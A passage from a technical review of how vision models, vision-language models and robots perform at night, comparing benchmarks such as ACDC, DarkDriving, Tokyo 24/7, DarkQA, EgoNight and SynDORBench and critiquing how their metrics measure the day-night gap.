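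The measure rewards a model for abstaining in the right places and penalises it for abstaining everywhere.

*ACDC* averages UIoU over many thresholds to avoid depending on one. DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network trained on ACDC's night images, scored 59.2 at night when it never abstained and 59.1 when it abstained based on its own confidence. With the annotators' invalid masks in place of its confidence, it scored 67.1. Knowing which regions were unreadable would therefore have helped a lot, but the network's confidence did not identify them. Average confidence predicted accuracy on whole datasets fairly well in the experiments by Guillory and colleagues, so the average can evidently be good even when the confidence values for individual pixels are poor.

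The same experiment helps explain why night scores on ACDC are low. Without abstaining, DeepLabv3+ scored 14.3 points lower at night than an equivalent network trained and tested in rain. With the annotators' masks, the gap was 7.9 points. Nearly half of the 14.3-point gap therefore came from regions that people could not identify either.

### Night scores on ACDC

The newer results use ordinary mIoU, so models have to guess in unreadable regions.

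In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) combined two large pretrained encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. They kept both fixed and trained the rest of the system on daytime images from Cityscapes. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives scores for SegFormer-B5, an earlier transformer. In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) trained a compact network on ACDC's labels. The table compares these systems with two networks from the original ACDC paper.

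| Network | Street labels used in training | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet (2021 result) | Cityscapes | 29.0 | 46.4 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| SegFormer-B5 | Cityscapes | 40.3 | 69.2 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | Cityscapes | 57.9 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| HRNet (2021 result) | ACDC | 65.3 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| LiDSeg with PIDNet-L | Foggy Cityscapes, then ACDC | 64.6 | 74.0 | 78.6 | 77.2 |

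The papers may not all have tested on the same part of ACDC, so small differences between their scores mean little. But large pretrained encoders have nearly doubled the night score of networks that never trained on night street labels. Bai and colleagues' system beat the networks trained on ACDC by about 9 points in fog but trailed them by about 7 points at night. Pretraining on varied images therefore seems to make up for a lack of labelled fog images, but not for a lack of labelled night images.

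Night scores have improved little among networks trained on ACDC labels. LiDSeg scored about the same at night in 2026 as HRNet had in 2021, though with 40 million parameters instead of 66 million. Leta and colleagues' method adjusts each channel of the features as a whole, and they suggest it works less well at night because the changes to an image are less alike across channels. The correlation between channels is above 0.8 for changes caused by fog, rain and snow, but only about 0.5 for those at night. Uneven lamplight adds to the problem, as it may with batch normalisation.

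Measuring a day-night gap also requires a daytime score, which most of these papers leave out. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, report one for REIN, which adds small trainable parts to a large pretrained encoder. They took a version trained on Cityscapes, trained it further on ACDC images, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Further training on ACDC | Night mIoU | Clear-day mIoU | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
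|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-day images | 57.8 | 78.6 | 20.8 points | 26% |
| Images from all conditions | 62.1 | 78.8 | 16.7 points | 21% |

This gap is much smaller than older networks had, but still large. Adding labelled night, fog, rain and snow images closed only about a fifth of it. Darkness may not have caused the rest, because the clear-day and night scores come from different sets of images. The night validation set has only 106 images, and *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), a study of object detection, notes that the set contains no buses.

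Rare classes can distort the result on the larger test set too. When the ACDC researchers trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for fog, rain, snow and night, the night network scored highest of the four on roads (94.7). It scored lower than the others on things that are usually unlit, such as the sky (84.2, against at least 97.6) and traffic signs (54.4, against at least 71.7). On trucks, a rare class, it scored 8.3, while the others scored 62 to 69. Its mean score was 11.7 points below the average for the other three networks, and trucks alone account for about 3 of those points.

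The network trained only on night images also performed well in other conditions. It scored 58.5 in fog, while the network trained only on fog scored 40.7 at night. The same asymmetry appeared with rain and snow.

For the older test sets, *FisherTune* (2025) reports results with the large version of DINOv2, trained in full on Cityscapes. The model scored 62.7 on Dark Zurich, where RefineNet had scored 28.5 in 2020, but 47.7 on Nighttime Driving. Earlier networks had usually done slightly better on Nighttime Driving than on Dark Zurich. Darkness doesn't easily explain a reversal this large, which is another reason to be wary of a test with 50 images.

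### Detecting pedestrians and cars

Object detection has similar problems with unpaired images. Shapiro and colleagues trained EVA-02, a large pretrained transformer, to detect objects in all of ACDC's conditions. Its average precision was 25.6 at night and 32.3 on clear days, a relative gap of 21%. It was 53.0 in fog. Fog cannot make objects easier to see, so the foggy images must contain easier scenes or objects, and the night images could also contain harder ones.

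Progress in detection also seems slower at night. *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026) improved on an earlier method by 9.5 points in rain, 6.3 in snow and 4.0 in fog, but by only 1.9 at night.

BDD100K has far more night images for detection than ACDC. Its training set has 36,728 images tagged as daytime and 27,971 tagged as night, all with boxes around objects, and its validation set has another 3,929 night images. Researchers usually train a detector on the daytime images and test it on the night ones. The dataset's size keeps sampling error low, but its day and night images are unpaired.

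Neumann, Karg and colleagues introduced the NightOwls pedestrian dataset in 2018. It has about 279,000 frames from 40 video sequences filmed in three European countries, mainly at night but also at dawn and dusk. The best detector in the original paper had a log-average miss rate of about 18% on the standard test. NightOwls has no matching daytime set, so it cannot measure a day-night gap.

Streets often have fewer pedestrians at night, as on the route that Rößle and colleagues drove, and this affects some scores more than others. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and raises one false alarm in every five images, both by day and at night. If there are two pedestrians per image by day, 1.6 of its 1.8 boxes per image are correct, a precision of 89%. If there is one pedestrian in every two images at night, 0.4 of its 0.6 boxes per image are correct, a precision of 67%. Average precision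 would fall even though the detector works as well as before. Log-average miss rate avoids this problem because it compares detectors at fixed numbers of false alarms per image.

Pedestrian size can bias the comparison in the other direction. A person 80 metres away is half as tall in the image as a person 40 metres away, and small pedestrians are harder to detect. At night, annotators may see only people within reach of the headlights or under a street lamp. The labelled pedestrians are then nearer and larger on average than those labelled by day, which makes the night test easier than detecting pedestrians on a real street at night. Comparing pedestrians of the same height in pixels removes this effect, but the people nobody labelled are still missing from the test.

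Missing labels cause two kinds of scoring error. If a detector finds a pedestrian whom the annotator missed, the test counts a false alarm, but if the detector misses the same person, the test counts no error. A better detector can therefore score lower because it finds unlabeled pedestrians.

### DarkDriving

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided many of these problems in *DarkDriving* by filming on a closed test track. Their dataset has 9,538 pairs of day and night images that line up to within centimetres. The 69-acre track belongs to Chang'an University in China and has intersections, curves and street lights. The researchers kept other cars parked in the same positions by day and at night, and varied the street lights and the cars' headlights to create 12 lighting conditions.

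Human drivers cannot repeat a route precisely enough for this, so the car drove itself. The method has five steps:

1. A person drives the route once at about 9 miles per hour while the car records its position and speed.
2. The car follows that recorded path by itself, once by day and once at night. It finds its position by comparing lidar measurements with a detailed three-dimensional map of the track.
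3. The camera takes 10 pictures per second by day and 6 at night, which allows longer exposures in the dark.
4. For each daytime picture, a program finds the night picture taken from the nearest position and angle, and rejects the pair if the difference is above a limit of 5 centimetres.
5. Four people check the pairs and remove any with visible misalignment or with a person or vehicle that appears in only one picture.

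The program found 13,811 pairs, and human checkers removed almost a third of them. The matching used lidar, which does not need daylight, so it did not depend on recognising anything in the dark images.

Wang and colleagues used the pairs mainly to test low-light enhancement, which brightens or restores a dark image before a detector processes it. They measured how close each enhanced night image came to its daytime partner, and how well the detector YOLOv11 found cars in the enhanced images. They tested two versions of the detector, one trained on the general dataset COCO and one trained further on daytime images from the track. The table shows some of the results. AP50 is average precision when a box has to overlap the real object by at least half.

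| Night images | Similarity to day (decibels) | AP50, COCO training | AP50, further daytime training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enhanced | 6.6 | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| LLFormer | 23.0 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 23.7 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| SNR-Aware | 28.6 | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Enhancing an image can make it look much more like the daytime scene but worse for detection. LLFormer and Retinexformer raised similarity to the daytime images by more than 16 decibels but cut the COCO-trained detector's score almost in half. Only SNR-Aware, which produced the closest match, improved that detector's score.

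Further training on daytime images from the track lowered the score on unenhanced night images from 0.316 to 0.166. The detector probably became too specialised in how the track looks by day. Training on more images of the place where a detector is tested can therefore widen the day-night gap if all of them are well lit.

The score of 0.550 is less impressive than it seems because Wang and colleagues split each sequence at random into training and test pairs. Many test images therefore probably show almost the same view as a training image taken less than a metre away. SNR-Aware could have learned what this track looks like by day instead of how to recover detail in dark images. On front-camera images from nuScenes, a dataset filmed on public roads, it raised a camera-only detector's average precision from 0.134 to only 0.148. Splitting DarkDriving by route would give a fairer test.

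The DarkDriving paper gives no detection score for the daytime images paired with its night images, so the day-night gap remains unknown, even though the dataset is unusually well suited to measuring it. Only cars are labeled, because the closed track had few other road users, so the dataset can't be used to measure how many more pedestrians a detector misses in the dark than in daylight.

### Finding a place across day and night

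In place recognition, a program tries to find where a photograph was taken by searching a database of images with known locations. Those images are usually from daytime, so to locate a night photograph the program has to measure the distance between night and day features.

An encoder turns the query photograph and every database image into feature vectors, and the program returns the nearest ones. Suppose the query would have features q by day, and darkness adds a shift s. Its squared distance to a database image with features x becomes

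‖q + s − x‖² = ‖q − x‖² + 2s · (q − x) + ‖s‖²

The last term is the same for every database image, so only the middle term can change which image is nearest. The direction of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, as in the example of the bicycle and the car. Even a small shift towards the features of the wrong street can cause an error.

Tokyo 24/7, introduced by Torii, Arandjelović and colleagues in *24/7 Place Recognition by View Synthesis* (2015), is the usual test of place recognition across day and night. It has 315 phone photographs, a third each from day, sunset and night, to be matched against a database of about 76,000 street views. A match is correct if it lies within 25 metres of the photograph's true position. In *Towards Seamless Adaptation of Pre-trained Models for Visual Place Recognition* (2024), Lu, Zhang and colleagues used DINOv2 and got the first match right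 for 94.0% of the photographs.

That figure averages over all three times of day, which can hide a gap between them. An accuracy of 94.0% means about 19 errors. If all of them were among the 105 night photographs, accuracy at night would be 82%. Papers should report accuracy on the night photographs separately, though the sampling error on so few would still be several percentage points.

Aachen Day-Night requires more precision. A program has to calculate the exact position and direction of the camera that took a night photograph, using a three-dimensional model of the city built from daytime photographs. It finds distinctive points in the night photograph, such as the corner of a window, describes each with a feature vector, and matches them to points in the model. With enough correct matches, it can use geometry to calculate the camera's position. A few wrong matches have little effect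 because they are inconsistent with the rest.

The first version of the Aachen Day-Night dataset, from Sattler, Maddern and colleagues (2018) in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*, has 824 day photographs and 98 night photographs to locate. Active Search, a method based on hand-designed features, placed 96.6% of the day photographs within 5 metres and 10 degrees of their true position and orientation, but only 43.9% of the night photographs. A later version has 191 night photographs. On that version, *LoFTR* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which learns to match images directly, reached 99.0% both by day and at night within the same limits. Within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, it still did worse at night, scoring 78.5% compared with 88.7% by day.

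Making night images look like day does not necessarily help with matching. In *What to Learn*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used recordings from a robot that repeated one outdoor path every hour for 30 hours, and compared one daytime run with nine at night. When they trained a network only to make night images look like day, the robot's position errors were much larger than with the original night images. Training the network to produce images with matchable points reduced the errors.

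### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

Track tests measure whether a car stops in time, which image datasets can't measure. They test the whole vehicle, including its headlights, brakes and any radar, so the result alone doesn't prove whether the camera recognises people well at night.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, first found a day-night gap in real crashes. In a 2022 study, IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino compared vehicles with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Vehicles with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but there was no clear difference on dark roads without street lights.

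The institute then added a night test to its ratings. On an unlit track, a car drives at 25 or 37 miles per hour toward an adult-sized dummy that crosses the road or stands near its edge. The car uses low beams in some runs and high beams in others. In the first results, published in 2022, 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and 12 earned the lowest rating or no credit.

An IIHS experiment published in 2025 varied both the street lighting and the dummy's clothing. Three cars approached the dummy at 25 miles per hour with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux. A Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips, which help human drivers see pedestrians, made detection worse for the Honda and the Mazda. Reflecting more light therefore doesn't guarantee that a pedestrian will be recognized. The strips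 may break up the familiar outline of a person, but a test of the whole car can't confirm that.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued the US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in 2024. It sets a stricter limit on stray light, allowing at most 0.2 lux of ambient light in the dark tests. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux. The rule requires cars to avoid touching the dummy. The dark tests use both low and high beams, at speeds of up to about 40 miles per hour depending on the dummy's movement.

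At 0.2 lux, a camera can detect almost nothing without headlights. According to the formula of Goesele and colleagues, a pixel one micrometre wide behind an f/1.8 lens would collect about 0.1 photons in a hundredth of a second, and a pixel three times as wide would collect about one photon. The dark test therefore largely tests how the headlights and sensors work together.

As issued, the rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Their main trade association challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The association objected in particular to the requirement to avoid all contact, which it called impractical with available technology.

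## Low-light tests of vision-language models and robots

A vision-language model can sometimes answer a test question correctly without using the image, a problem that tests of detectors don't have. If the question is whether a bathroom contains a mirror, "yes" is a good guess in any light. To find out how much a model recognises in the dark, researchers have to compare its score with that of a model that receives only the text of the question.

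### Dark rooms in DarkQA

Park and colleagues included this comparison in DarkQA, which has about 9,400 question-image pairs drawn from 3,911 views of 52 indoor scenes. The questions cover the type of room, whether the room suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether a certain object is present, an object's colour, and which object is closest. A program wrote the questions and answers by fixed rules from the labels of the 3D scenes. Each question comes with a short list of possible answers.

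The test gives models each picture in its original form and at five lower exposures, 2 to 9 EV darker, with and without sensor noise simulated using Wei and colleagues' noise model. Every vision-language model became less accurate as the pictures got darker, and noise lowered accuracy further at the same brightness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best throughout, ahead of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

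The noise may be too strong at the milder levels. Park and colleagues simulate it by cutting the light by a factor of 100 to 300, adding shot noise and amplifying the signal back, and then they dim the picture to the chosen level. They describe the noise as depending on the level, but they give the same range of factors for all five levels. If the range is the same, a picture with a quarter of the original light has as much noise as one taken with a hundredth of the light or less. The test would still show that noise does harm, but it would exaggerate the harm in a slightly dim room.

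At 9 EV, some models scored below GPT-4, which received only the text. At the two darkest levels, some models scored 30 to 35%. Random guessing would score 33.35%, so these scores are no evidence that the models used the images. Accuracy fell most on questions about colour and room type. On colour questions, it fell below the text-only baseline at both 7.5 and 9 EV.

At the darkest level, the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89.36% of the objects that were present but wrongly reported only 4.96% of those that were absent. It still picked up some information about the objects, since it answered "yes" about twice as often when the object was there. On the other questions it kept giving the same answers. It called 67.0% of rooms living rooms, when the true share was 32.4%. It also called 87.7% of objects black, which was a fair description of the pixels, but only 15.0% of the objects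 were black.

Mild dimming without noise can be almost harmless. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models on MMBench, a general set of questions about pictures. Its strongest darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a slight blur like that of frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. Seeing the pictures raised the models' scores by 44 to 51 points, so they were not simply guessing from the text. These results don't conflict with DarkQA's, because DarkQA's darkest pictures have only 16 brightness levels left.

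### Enhancement and a check against real photographs

Park and colleagues also brightened the noisy pictures with low-light enhancement programs before giving them to the models. One program, DarkIR, clearly raised accuracy at 7.5 and 9 EV but lowered it at 2, 4 and 6 EV. Even where DarkIR helped, the models were less accurate than on well-lit pictures. The researchers suspect that such programs work best at particular levels of darkness. A robot using one would therefore need a way to detect when to switch it off.

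Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a version of that idea in *RoboStressBench*, a test of difficult pictures for robots. Their system identifies what is wrong with a picture, such as underexposure or a reflection, and then has an image editor correct it. This raised a small open model's average accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. The average covers all kinds of difficulty, so it doesn't show how much the system helps in the dark. An image editor can also invent details, which is a risk if the robot has to act on them.

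DarkQA's dark pictures are artificial, so Park and colleagues checked them against real ones. They took pairs of well-lit and dark indoor photographs from an existing dataset, darkened each well-lit photograph by computer, and compared the result with the real dark one from the same pair.

| Method of darkening | Similarity (decibels) | Difference in noise distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dimming only | 25.39 | 14.8 |
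| Dimming and simulated noise | 26.06 | 3.3 |

Adding noise made the pictures only slightly more similar to real dark photographs overall, but it brought the noise pattern much closer to that of a real camera. This supports using the noisy version of the test. The check compared pictures, not the models' answers, so it doesn't show that models make the same mistakes on real dark photographs. All the real photographs also came from one type of camera.

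### GPT-4o and people on the same dark images

Park and colleagues ran a second experiment with OpenEQA, a set of open-ended questions about places that a camera has moved through. They darkened the images, added noise, and gave the questions to GPT-4o and to people. A language model graded the answers.

| Drop in EV | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 74.2% |
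| 7.5 | 66.8% | 50.7% |

When images were darkened by 7.5 EV, GPT-4o lost 11% of its original score and people lost 40%. This is evidence that the model could use details in the dark files that people could not see. A model receives pixel values as numbers, so it can easily distinguish a white wall with a value of 24 out of 255 at 7.5 EV from a surface with a value of 20. On an ordinary screen, the same wall is 181 times dimmer than the screen's normal white. A fairer test would let people brighten the files first.

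The result does not show that GPT-4o sees better than a person in a dark room. Human eyes adapt to darkness over many minutes, but they have little chance to do so when looking at a picture on a screen, and a person in the room can move closer or turn their head. GPT-4o may also have guessed more. Some of its 66.8% probably came from knowing what homes usually contain, and testing it on the same questions without the images would show how much. The people's scores come from 32 scenes, which is enough to make a drop of 34 points convincing but not to measure it precisely.

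### EgoNight

Real nights change more than exposure, so tests with filmed or rendered scenes usefully complement tests with darkened pictures. EgoNight, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has 3,658 questions about 90 first-person videos. Fifty computer-rendered videos and 20 filmed in Sofia each have a matching daytime video, but the other 20, night videos from Oxford, do not. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and people corrected them, using the daytime videos where possible.

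The models answer in their own words, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. People checked 300 of its grades and agreed with 95.67% of them. GPT-4.1 also had the highest average score at night, 30.9%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 30.6%. The best open model, InternVL3-8B, scored 20.1%.

On the question types that apply both by day and at night, performance was 32.8% lower at night on the rendered videos and 25.0% lower on those from Sofia. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative drops, though the latter is more likely. The ten models averaged 17.4% on the rendered night videos, which implies a daytime score of about 50% if the drop is in percentage points and about 26% if it is relative. These estimates are rough because the night average includes one question type that has no daytime version.

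The results at the three difficulty levels of the rendered videos also fit a relative drop better. Average accuracy was 18.5% in moderately dark videos, 15.9% in very dark and grainy ones, and 13.0% when motion blur was added. A starting accuracy of 26% fits this gradual decline, while a starting accuracy of 50% would mean that moderate darkness lowered accuracy far more than all the later changes combined. If the drop is relative, the absolute gap is only about 8 percentage points on the rendered videos and 6 on the Sofia videos.

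Two choices in the design probably widen the gap. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write questions that would be harder to answer in low light, so EgoNight measures difficult cases rather than typical ones. The reply "it is impossible to tell from the video" is also marked wrong unless the reference answer agrees. In one example, a model read the price of milk from the daytime video but replied that the night video was too dark. That reply got no credit, although it is much more useful than a wrong price. UIoU, by contrast, rewards a street-labelling network for abstaining in the right places.

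The Oxford videos show how hard it is to write a good night test without daytime images. Zhang and colleagues judged the lighting in these videos to be more difficult than in the other two sets, yet models scored highest on the Oxford videos, probably because the annotators could only ask about what they could make out themselves.

### Perception, reasoning and fine-tuning

Models' scores fell more at night on questions about recognising objects, reading text and recalling the order of scenes than on questions about navigation and counting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that navigation and counting depend more on context and on how a scene changes over time. A simpler explanation is that the models were already poor at these tasks by day, so their scores had less room to fall. Comparing relative drops reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a lucky guess is as likely at night as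 by day.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 70% of the videos and tested it on the rest. They trained either the image encoder or the language model and kept the other fixed.

| Night questions | Before | Encoder trained | Language model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 8.4% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| Text | 18.4% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Navigation | 17.9% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
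| Counting | 16.6% | 16.9% | 24.3% |

Training only the language model worked at least as well as training the encoder. With only the language model trained, the encoder's image features stayed the same, so if the gain came from better recognition, those features must already have contained much of the necessary information. This would fit the evidence from LIS, where a better network extracted usable detail from the same dark photographs.

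But some of the gain may not come from better recognition, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which answers are common in a dataset and how to phrase them. It could also teach a model never to reply that a scene is too dark, which would raise its score under this marking scheme without improving its vision. Testing the fine-tuned model on daytime scenes, and again with the images removed, would help separate these effects. Fine-tuning on the rendered videos alone did raise accuracy on real ones from 14.8% to 20.6%, so the model had not simply memorised details of the rendered rooms.

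### Matching night videos to daytime ones

EgoNight's retrieval task measures the feature gap more directly. Given a ten-second nighttime clip, a model must find the same place among ten daytime clips, so chance accuracy is 10%. For encoders such as DINOv2, a candidate's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its frames and any frame of the query. Vision-language models rate each pair of clips from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task with daytime queries, which provides the day-to-day baseline needed to interpret a feature distance.

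| Model | Rendered, day query | Rendered, night query | Sofia, day query | Sofia, night query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 45.7% | 28.7% | 84.5% | 74.5% |
| Perception Encoder | 65.4% | 41.6% | 89.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 54.1% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.4% | 27.7% | 73.9% | 56.3% |

DINOv2 lost 17.0 points on the rendered videos, or 37% of its daytime score, and 10.0 points on the Sofia videos, or 12%. The rendered clips were harder even by day, probably because they all show similar indoor rooms, while the Sofia clips include shops, streets and offices. A shift in features is more likely to cause a wrong match when the candidates' features are close together. The same amount of darkness could therefore lower the score by very different amounts, depending on how similar the candidates are.

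The prompting method affected the results even more than the lighting did. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the rendered clips in one prompt, it found the right place for only 10.5% of the daytime queries, no better than chance, and for 28.5% of the night queries. A vision-language model's low scores on long videos may therefore have little to do with darkness.

Darkness had less effect on estimates of distance. On the rendered videos, the average relative error of UniK3D, the most accurate of four depth-estimation models, rose from 22.4% by day to 25.3% at night. Depth Anything's error rose less, from 29.7% to 30.2%, but that model was already less accurate by day.

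### SynDORBench

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a person is visible in a picture. The researchers rendered one person at a time in three outdoor scenes, at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera. The distances come from a British standard for how many pixels per metre a human viewer needs for tasks such as recognising someone. The pictures show day, night or simulated night vision, which brightens the night picture, removes noise and increases contrast.

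A person in the scene may be impossible to see at night, so Yee and colleagues had people label 2,000 pictures by whether the figure was visible, then trained a program to label the rest. The program agreed with the human labels 90.5% of the time, so perhaps one night label in ten is wrong. Such errors make small differences between models hard to interpret.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three distances. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "visible" and "not visible", so a model can't do well on it by always giving the same answer.

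| Model | Day accuracy | Night accuracy | Night macro-F1 | Night-vision macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x (detector) | 78.0% | 54.7% | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 64.3% | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8% | 68.4% | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 99.5% | 78.8% | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0% | 86.3% | 52.4 | 53.1 |

Gemma 3 4B has the highest accuracy, and Yee and colleagues name it as one of the two strongest models overall, but its macro-F1 at night suggests that it answered "yes" to almost everything. Each picture contains a person, so "yes" is always correct by day and correct for most of the night pictures. In DarkQA, LLaVA-OneVision had the opposite problem and answered "no" to almost everything. Either habit can produce high accuracy without good vision when it matches most of the correct answers.

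The day figures have the same weakness, since they only measure how often a model detects a person who is present. Detection still fell clearly with distance. By day, YOLO11x found 95% of people at 5.4 metres and 53% at 23 metres, while InternVL3-8B's rate fell from almost 100% to 80%. A detector already near its limit in daylight can tolerate little added difficulty from darkness.

Night-vision processing helped most of the models in the table but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse. As with DarkIR, the benefit depends on more than picture quality. Yee and colleagues tested only small models, of up to about 8 billion parameters, because larger ones are slow and expensive to run on a camera feed, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform.

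### Robots that stop using colour

A robot can also fail because of what it learned in order to cope with changing light. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. They shone a coloured spotlight on the robot's workspace, using both random settings and settings chosen to cause failures. Night scenes also contain strong, coloured, uneven lamps, although the spotlight adds light and so doesn't test darkness.

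In simulation, the model SmolVLA completed 89.4% of object-handling tasks under ordinary light, 7.8% under random spotlights and none under the worst spotlight. Watanabe and colleagues then trained it on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Its success rate under both kinds of spotlight rose to more than 90%, higher than its original rate under ordinary light.

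When the researchers removed all colour from the camera images, the original model's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. The retrained model scored 89.8% with colour and 90.5% without it. It had apparently learned to ignore colour, a drawback that the standard tasks did not reveal because they rarely require a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour.

The researchers confirmed the problem with a real robot arm. One task was to pick up a ball and put it in a bin, and the other was to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape.

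| Training images | One ball, ordinary light | One ball, spotlight | Two colours, ordinary light | Two colours, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties altered | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Hue left unchanged | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

A robot that could grasp perfectly but could not see colour would pick the right one of two balls half the time. The retrained robot succeeded 48.8% of the time, which is close to that, and in 90% of its failures it grasped the wrong ball. Leaving hue unchanged during training restored the robot's use of colour and kept its protection against the spotlight. Each two-colour result comes from 80 trials and is uncertain by about 10 points, much less than the difference between 48.8% and 95.0%.

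The remedy did not work for a second model, π0.5, which succeeded with the two colours only 47.5% of the time before any retraining and 51.3% after training with hue left unchanged. It mostly failed by choosing the wrong ball, and the researchers suspect its original training is the cause. Altering only the brightness and saturation of training images evidently can't teach a model to distinguish colours, though it can preserve that ability in a model that already has it.

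Random colour changes during training also raised night accuracy on CODaN, but models rarely need colour to recognise its objects, such as bicycles and boats. In a car that has to read traffic lights, a similar gain could hide a serious loss of colour recognition. A night test should therefore include some questions that require colour to answer.

### Results from newer models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested several newer ones on real driving videos filmed at night or in rain, snow or fog. Each video comes with three multiple-choice questions of increasing difficulty. On the night videos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86.5% correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 84.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 83.2%.

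These scores are far above those on EgoNight, but the videos and questions are different, and choosing from four options is easier than answering freely. Roads at night are also lit by headlights and often by street lamps. GPT-6 Luna still got 11% of the easiest night questions wrong. Those questions cover basic judgements, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. The real videos have no daytime versions, so the scores cannot be used to measure a day-night gap for any of these models.

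Wu and colleagues report much lower scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, which correctly answered 41.8% and 44.3% of the questions about badly underexposed robot scenes. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 60.1%. All the models had to answer within 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which left almost no room for written reasoning and may have held back the commercial models. Darkness was not the main difficulty, since GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% over the whole test and only 21.8% on pictures of stacked objects. Each type of difficulty has its own pictures and questions, so these comparisons are rough.

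In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation test from November, several open models did slightly better at night than by day. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 42.3% of night scenes and 39.0% of day scenes, but only 32.7% of dusk scenes. Darkness is unlikely to have helped. The lighting groups contain different scenes, and some routes are presumably easier than others.

GRAPE-Bench also pairs clean videos with artificially altered copies, including simulated night driving. On the altered videos, the open model MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2-8B in all four kinds of bad conditions, but on real videos Cosmos-Reason2-8B won in all four. The 0.94 correlation between models' scores on EgoNight's rendered and Sofia videos seems to conflict with this, but those models differ widely in ability, and the strongest ones lead on almost any test. Simulated darkness can probably separate a strong model from a weak one, but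 choosing between two similar models for use at night requires real night images.

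## What attempts to close the gap reveal

Each method for closing the day-night gap also tests a possible cause of it. If changing one thing about a network or its images raises the night score more than the day score, that thing probably explains part of the gap. A method that adds five points to both scores improves the network but leaves the gap unchanged.

Luo and colleagues compared low-light enhancement, AdaBN, CIConv and their own method, Similarity Min-Max, on the same daytime networks. CIConv is Lengyel and colleagues' colour-invariant layer, which converts an image into an edge map that depends little on light intensity. The table shows night accuracy on CODaN and night mIoU on two street-image datasets.

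| Method | CODaN | Nighttime Driving | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.32 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Enhancement (six programs) | 56.68 to 58.72 | 25.1 to 32.7 | 23.4 to 28.3 |
| AdaBN | 54.25 | 37.2 | 31.1 |
| CIConv | 60.32 | 41.2 | 34.5 |
| Similarity Min-Max | 65.87 | 44.9 | 40.2 |

### Brightening the image first

Enhancing the images is the most obvious remedy, and it leaves the network unchanged. All six enhancement programs raised the score on CODaN by 3.4 to 5.4 points but lowered it on both sets of street images. On Dark Zurich, the drop ranged from 2.3 to 7.2 points.

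Luo and colleagues attribute these losses to the complex light sources on streets. A program that brightens an unlit pavement can also turn the area around a street lamp plain white, and it amplifies the noise in dark areas along with the signal. The task is also harder on street scenes, because the network has to find the outline of everything in view, whereas on CODaN it only has to name one kind of object.

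Whether enhancement helps seems to depend on the task, even when the photographs come from the same dataset. In *Watching it in Dark*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested enhancement programs on ExDark. Five of six improved a network's score for naming objects, by up to 3.3 points. But when a detector had to locate objects, all seven programs tested lowered its score, from 58.7 to between 51.4 and 57.1. The researchers suggest that the noise these programs introduce harms locating objects more than naming them.

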